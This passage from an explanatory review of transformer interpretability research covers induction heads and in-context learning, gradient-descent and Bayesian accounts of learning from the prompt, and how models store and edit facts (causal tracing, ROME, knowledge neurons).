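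A bug in their code caused an error in their diagram of the connections between heads. In the corrected version, the induction heads still depend on the previous-token head, but two of them also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. There is also a second way to build an induction head, which uses much the same algorithm but gives the components different jobs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends one position further along.

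### Other groups find induction heads too

Two outside researchers published their own checks alongside that work, by invitation. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers. His team replaced the heads' real attention with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. The textbook algorithm therefore describes most, but not all, of what this head does. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads that met the definition in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, publicly available models that also have MLP layers.

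Later studies agree. The usual test scores a head from 0 to 1 by how much attention it puts on the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest score in each of eight small open models was between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 by chance.

A head can score high without being important for copying. Zeroing the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three of these models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth reduced copying about as much or more, so even simple copying does not depend on attention alone.

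### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They did not measure this by the number of tasks a model can learn from examples. Instead, they measured how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_k$ is the average loss at the $k$-th token, and a lower loss means better prediction. (They subtract in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) They studied 34 transformers over training and made six arguments.

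The timing is consistent with induction heads causing in-context learning. They formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the in-context learning score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 nats in the same window. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on (geometric) average. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never improved much. But something else might have changed in the same window.

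Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each position's key also included some of the previous position's key. This let a head match on the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time, keeping the attention patterns of later heads unchanged, and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their largest models.

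The remaining arguments are about how far this extends. Some heads in a model with 13 billion parameters met the definition of an induction head but also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Olsson and colleagues argue that the known mechanism could produce such behaviour by matching similar meanings instead of identical tokens. Their measurements also looked much the same in small and large models, which they take as a reason to expect the same mechanism in both.

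They rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about large models was therefore tentative from the start. Olsson and colleagues point out that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which could form at the same time as induction heads and together matter more.

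The researchers were also puzzled that the in-context learning score settled at about 0.4 nats in every model with at least two layers, whatever its size. Larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so the score must leave out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

The translation example has another possible explanation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or their meanings and work in parallel with the heads that copy individual tokens. They found that the concept-level heads are responsible for translating words, while the token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word.

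### Function-vector heads

Two other groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had proposed a different mechanism for learning from examples. When the prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, up:", certain heads add a vector that represents the task, which here is finding opposites. Adding this function vector when the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt, as in "hot: small, big: cold, up:". They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task and measured how much this helped:

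$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for the correct answer $y$. They used the repeated-sequence test for induction heads.

Few of the heads in the top 2% for induction were also in the top 2% for function vectors. The overlap was zero in seven models and 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads might therefore do damage only because some of them also carry function vectors. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa.

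They used mean ablation on 1–20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Without the exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, but less than ablating function-vector heads. With the exclusion, ablating induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had about the same effect.

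The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers but selected induction heads by their attention patterns. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used to select them, so the result is not circular. It is good evidence that pure induction heads contribute little to this kind of learning in the larger models they tested.

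When Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss score instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. This largely explains the conflict with the 2022 results. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three newly trained models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads also mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads for the token-loss score.

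Their results also suggest why. Ablating function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the effect then mostly levelled off, whereas ablating induction heads raised it by more and more as the text went on. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 at both token 50 and token 500, the difference between the two losses stays the same, so the score doesn't change. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting late tokens, although the score suggests the opposite.

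Induction heads contributed more to few-shot performance in the other two models than in the ordinary one. In the model that had grown from a four-layer network, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four of the original heads, and ten of the twelve came from just two. How much a model depends on induction heads may therefore vary with how it was trained, even among models of similar size.

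### Training models to have more induction, or less

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether encouraging induction improves learning from examples. They trained four versions of a model at each of three sizes (0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters), using the same amount of computation for every version of a given size. The first version was trained only on natural text. For the second, they added random spans of 20 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and gradually phased these out. The third used reversed copies, and the fourth used a mixture of both kinds.

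They then ablated the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer (about one head) and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Copied spans added: induction heads | Copied spans added: random heads |
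|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Ablating induction heads hurt performance more than ablating random heads in every case, including the versions with reversed copies. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt, who got the same result when they did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors. Sabry and Belz did not exclude those heads. Ablating random heads improved the smallest model's performance by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

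Sabry and Belz mainly conclude that a model may not rely on a mechanism that is visible in it. In the two smaller sizes, the copied spans produced induction heads in earlier layers, but the models did no better on the tasks and depended less on those heads. The largest models, with 1 billion parameters, are less convincing evidence because the copied spans did not produce more induction at that size. The model trained on natural text did best, but it also had earlier and stronger induction heads, and 12 heads with a positive copying score compared with 6. The copied spans also replaced some natural text, which could explain part of the difference in performance.

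Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made more targeted changes to the training data. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated which training samples had contributed most to the formation of induction heads. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing up to 10% of the training samples, chosen by this estimate, made the heads form later and worsened the token-loss score. Duplicating the chosen samples made the heads form sooner and improved the score. Adding or removing random samples had little effect on the heads.

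This supports the 2022 claim as Olsson and colleagues defined it, at least in small models. But Chen and colleagues did not test few-shot tasks, and they acknowledge that something else could affect both the heads and the score. For example, repetitive text might improve a model's use of repetition through other components.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did the reverse and discouraged induction throughout training. Their method, called HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the second "Dursley" is left out. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a model of the same size trained normally. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on the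 induction test, compared with 12 in the normal model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 training steps, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the drop in copying.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model must produce an answer instead of copying it from the question, such as naming a country's capital. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. But some prompts contained the right answer among their examples, which rewards copying. Without those prompts, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The HAPAX model's token-loss score still got worse during training, though, while the normal model's score jumped. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that could not be copied, the jump disappeared.

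Yin and Steinhardt had found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, but never the reverse. They suggested that induction might help function-vector heads develop. Yet these heads still developed in the HAPAX model and remained important for these tasks, so they did not require a sudden wave of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the idea could still be true, because HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it.

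## Is learning from the prompt a form of gradient descent or Bayesian inference?

Small transformers trained only on linear regression learn from the examples in a prompt much as gradient descent would, and larger ones come close to the best Bayesian answer. The case that language models do either is much weaker. Independent tests undermined the main evidence that language models carry out gradient descent, and the models' predictions break rules that simple Bayesian predictors follow.

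### One attention layer can take one gradient step

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. According to the gradient-descent account, a transformer does something similar within a single forward pass, keeping its own weights fixed and using the examples in the prompt to train a much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

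Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and the small model is linear, $y = Wx$. Its loss is the average squared error, halved for convenience:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta W$, which gives a prediction for the query:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i x_i^{\top} \qquad\qquad \Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (x_i \cdot x_q)\, y_i$$

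The prediction is a weighted sum over the examples, which is also what an attention head produces. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that the two can be identical if the head leaves out the softmax, a simplification called linear attention. Let each example take up one position, with $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ as its residual stream, and let the query's stream be $e_q = (x_q, 0)$. Then choose

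$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}$$

The query's score for example $i$ is $x_q \cdot x_i$, and the head copies $y_i$, scaled and with its sign reversed. It therefore adds $-\Delta W x_q$ to the empty entry, and the output layer flips the sign. The head reverses the sign because it also updates the examples, replacing each $y_i$ with $y_i - \Delta W x_i$, the part the small model does not yet explain. A second identical layer then takes a second step.

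For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the learning rate is 0.2. The right answer is 6.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $y$ entry at the start | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $y$ entry after one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| $y$ entry after two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 |

In the first layer, the query's scores are 3 and 6, so the head adds −0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = −3. Ordinary gradient descent would move $W$ from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, which gives the same predictions, 3 and 4.5. The second step works only if example 1 can attend to example 2, which this construction allows but a decoder-only language model doesn't.

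### What trained networks do with regression problems

Training might find some other solution, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each, using new problems at every training step. The layer's loss matched that of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate, and its predictions were almost the same, even on inputs from a wider range than in training. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not change the loss. This evidence is unusually direct because it covers the weights as well as the behaviour. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) offers a reason for the match by showing that no other solution does better with one layer of linear attention.

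Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at every step, after tuning extra parameters for each layer. Networks with softmax and layer normalisation matched the construction less closely.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a standard transformer, with softmax and MLP layers, can take a gradient step and can also carry out ridge regression, which solves for the weights directly but favours small ones. They also trained networks of different depths on problems with eight-dimensional inputs. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least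 squares, the exact solution.

When they added noise to the examples, their large network matched the best possible Bayesian predictor:

$$\hat{w} = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}\right)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weights across problems. In the two-example case, with equal variances, this gives a weight of 10/(5 + 1) and a prediction of 5. The prediction is less than 6 because the examples might be noisy and weights near zero are more common.

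Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can both describe the same network, because the Bayesian account is mainly about which answer the network gives and the gradient-descent account is about how it gets there. A network could approximate the Bayesian answer by taking gradient steps or by some other method. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for the method in a trained network. They could read the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order one would expect. However, several algorithms compute these quantities, so finding them doesn't identify the method.

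### The claim about pretrained language models

All these networks trained on the kind of problem that they later faced in the prompt. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples is a by-product. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that they too perform a kind of gradient descent. If one drops the softmax, a head's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

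$$\left(W_{0} + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^{\top}\right) q$$

$W_0$ is the matrix the head would apply without any examples, and the sum runs over the tokens $x'_i$ of the examples. The examples act like an update to a weight matrix, with the same form as a gradient step on a linear layer. But in a real gradient step, the first vector in each term comes from the error on an example. Here it comes from the head's value matrix, and the algebra does not link it to any loss, so calling the update a gradient is an analogy.

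The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 examples from each of six classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, updating the weights by real gradient descent. In-context learning got right 86–89% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected, partly because in-context learning was more accurate overall. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in the prompt and only 73.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.5% for the original model. The two methods also changed the attention layers' outputs in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

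Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reran this comparison on the smaller model and got almost the same average, 0.187. But they found a flaw in the measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the original output. Let $z$ be the original output, and add to it two unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Both results are about twice as long as $z$, so after scaling, the two changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They share the term $-z$, and their similarity is

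$$\frac{(r - z)\cdot(r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{2\lVert z \rVert \cdot 2\lVert z \rVert} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Pure noise can therefore score higher than either of the published averages. Without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also ran the test on a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. On the five datasets they compared, the random model averaged about 0.09, the same as the trained model. On a second measure, based on changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher, about 0.22 against 0.15, but most of the difference came from one dataset. These results remove most of the support for the claim.

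Deutch and colleagues point out another mismatch between in-context learning and gradient descent. In a forward pass, a layer can use information only from earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning its update also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, but the similarity was still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. A gradient step on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. When the researchers put eight examples in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even for versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. The ten most likely next tokens also differed more between in-context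 learning and fine-tuning than between two orders of the same prompt.

These results count against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are less informative about gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 200 epochs, far more steps than a transformer has layers. They tried updating only one layer's value matrix, but could not search every possible hidden model. They also object that the construction needs query and key matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, unlike LLaMA's. This is a weak argument, because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

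### Testing whether language models are Bayesian

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, a language model learns many latent concepts, or tasks, from its training text and then uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one applies. The prediction is an average over the possible concepts $\theta$, weighted by how probable each one is given the examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

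$$p(z_{n+1} \mid z_{1:n}) = \int p(z_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid z_{1:n})\, d\theta$$

Researchers can't observe a language model's concepts, but they can test the Bayesian account without knowing them. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and the first flip is heads. A Bayesian predictor then gives a 76% chance of heads on the next flip. Another head would raise this to 81%, and a tail would lower it to 61%. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 76%. Imagining future flips doesn't change the prediction on average, because it provides no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

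Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4, learn from the prompt as a Bayesian model would. They gave the models a series of observations, such as 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and checked whether the generated values drifted more than a Bayesian model's would. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100, more of the models drifted. Most also failed the test when the data were numbers from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it on short text records of symptoms and diseases.

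Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This holds for predictors that treat the observations as interchangeable, as the coin example does, but text is rarely like that. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for trends or alternating patterns would not need to have the property they tested for, so the test doesn't rule out inference over a broader range of concepts. That broader account is much harder to test, since it can explain more kinds of behaviour.

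Order effects are also a problem for the simple Bayesian account, which treats examples as interchangeable and so implies that their order shouldn't matter. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders of the examples.

More recent tests have given mixed results. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

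In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked more recent models to state their probabilities. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule, while reasoning models could calculate exact answers to problems with a known solution. With code, reasoning models also came close on problems that have no exact formula. But writing out a calculation takes many passes through the model, so this success is not evidence that a single pass is Bayesian.

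### Predicting the shape of the activations

Another line of work tests the Bayesian account inside the network. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit, and someone starts reading at an unknown point. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If the next digit is also 1, it must be the random one, so a 0 comes next. In general, the reader holds a belief $b$, a row of probabilities over the source's hidden states, and updates it after each token $x$:

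$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A belief about three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose a source for which these points form a fractal, and calculated the fractal in advance. They trained a small transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, even on data left out of the fit, but collapsed to a point when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

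A second source had 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. A network that tracked only the next token could merge these, but the transformer kept them apart. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all layers combined, not from the last layer alone. This is better evidence than most probing results because the theory predicted a detailed shape beforehand, but it doesn't show how the network computes the beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which have a different architecture.

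The main finding has held up in an outside replication. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, used new code to train 16 transformers on the first source for ten times as long as in the original study. The fit to the Bayesian beliefs improved throughout training, as did the predictions. But in one run that was ten times longer again, the fit eventually got slightly worse and then began to level off. The network may have been settling on something close but not identical to the Bayesian beliefs.

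Ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare with a transformer's activations, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added some. A language model wrote text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching between neighbouring directions. A probe on a small transformer trained on this text recovered the Bayesian beliefs about the current direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The $R^2$ was 0.41 for a transformer trained on text that switched between the eight directions at random. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only a small part from predicting the next one.

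*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model trained on real text. In five of 13 candidate groups of features, a mixture of the features predicted the next token better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. The results for three random comparison groups show no such advantage, although a table caption lists one as passing. Steering the model along the candidate shapes gave less convincing evidence, because random groups often did as well. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The work had funding from Simplex, where Shai works, so it is not a fully independent check.

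## Where does a transformer keep facts?

A transformer probably does not keep a fact in any single place. In the most closely studied models, early and middle MLP layers supply much of the information about a subject while the network processes the subject's name, and attention heads later move the answer to the end of the prompt. The evidence that particular weights store a particular fact is weaker. Researchers can change a fact by editing one MLP layer, but editing layers where the fact did not seem to be stored works about as well.

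### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as a memory. Each neuron's input weights form a key $k_u$, which matches a pattern in the text. Its output weights form a value $v_u$, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern appears. In this notation, the layer's output is the same sum over neurons as before:

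$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

(These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.) For example, a key might match phrases about a period of time that end in "a", and its value might make "while" more likely as the next word.

Every MLP layer has this form, so the equation alone doesn't show that the layer stores anything. Geva and colleagues therefore examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons from each layer, found the 25 passages that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. In lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable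 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also presents evidence that such neurons are interpretable.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value by the unembedding and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron. It did for almost no neurons in layers 1–10 and for at most about 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values don't simply predict the next word. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. These results also concern patterns of text, and concluding that neurons store facts requires a further step.

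### Tracing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should answer "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably no longer give that answer. They then restored one activation to its value from the run without noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

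The recovery is the activation's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the restoration at every position and layer shows where the answer can be recovered. On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token (here the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the recovery depended on later MLP layers.

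"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concluded that middle MLP layers recognise the subject at its last token and output stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The paper conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. The measured effect of these layers depends partly on the method, since Zhang and Nanda found a much smaller effect when they swapped words in the prompt instead of adding noise to its embeddings.

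### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one MLP layer's output matrix, $W$. They treat this matrix as a store that turns keys into values. A key is now the activations of all the layer's neurons together, instead of one neuron's input weights. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key, $k_*$.
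2. Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neuron activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. For another subject with key $k$, the layer's output also moves in the direction $v_* - W k_*$, but only by the fraction

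$$\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit changes the output for each subject in proportion to a factor that is 1 for the Space Needle. If the factor is 0.02 for Big Ben, the edit changes the output for Big Ben by only 2% as much as it does for the Space Needle.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where the average trace had also peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

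### Tracing does not predict where editing works

Tracing and editing can agree on average but disagree about individual facts, so *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many of the traces pointed to layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT don't usually edit, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20. If a trace shows where a fact is, editing layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong trace there. The correlation between trace strength and editing success at layer 6 was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers.

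Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explains:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Strength of the trace at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The first figure probably reflects ROME's failure at the last tested layer more than fine differences between the others, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer. But the traces were also uninformative when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases or neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the trace explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation across all of these.

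They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others add. This fits the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, but it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model originally stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, though they don't reject the method. Their argument helps to separate two claims. The localisation claim, which is about activations, is that at "Needle" the residual stream in certain layers carries information that decides the answer. The storage claim, which is about weights, is that certain MLP layers contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. Tracing supports the first claim directly but the second only indirectly, because the stream at layer 15 contains whatever all the earlier layers added.

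*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. Causal tracing, gradients and ablation agreed on where recall takes place. The correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. These correlations compare whole layers, as in the 2022 study, so even the high one doesn't conflict with the finding about individual facts.

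### Do "knowledge neurons" hold knowledge?

In 2022, Damai Dai and others made a more specific claim, that a fact depends on just two to five "knowledge neurons". Their method scores a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value, $a_u$, and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\alpha_u = a_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma a_u)}{\partial a_u}\, d\gamma$$

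Setting the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other words.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. In "Carl cures ___ horses", "those" is correct and "that" is not. One neuron scored highly for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". The method therefore localised this grammatical distinction about as precisely as it localises facts.

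The second neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" is more common with plurals, which suggests that the neuron responds to which words often appear together. Zeroing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

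Niu and colleagues also found problems with ROME. After an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

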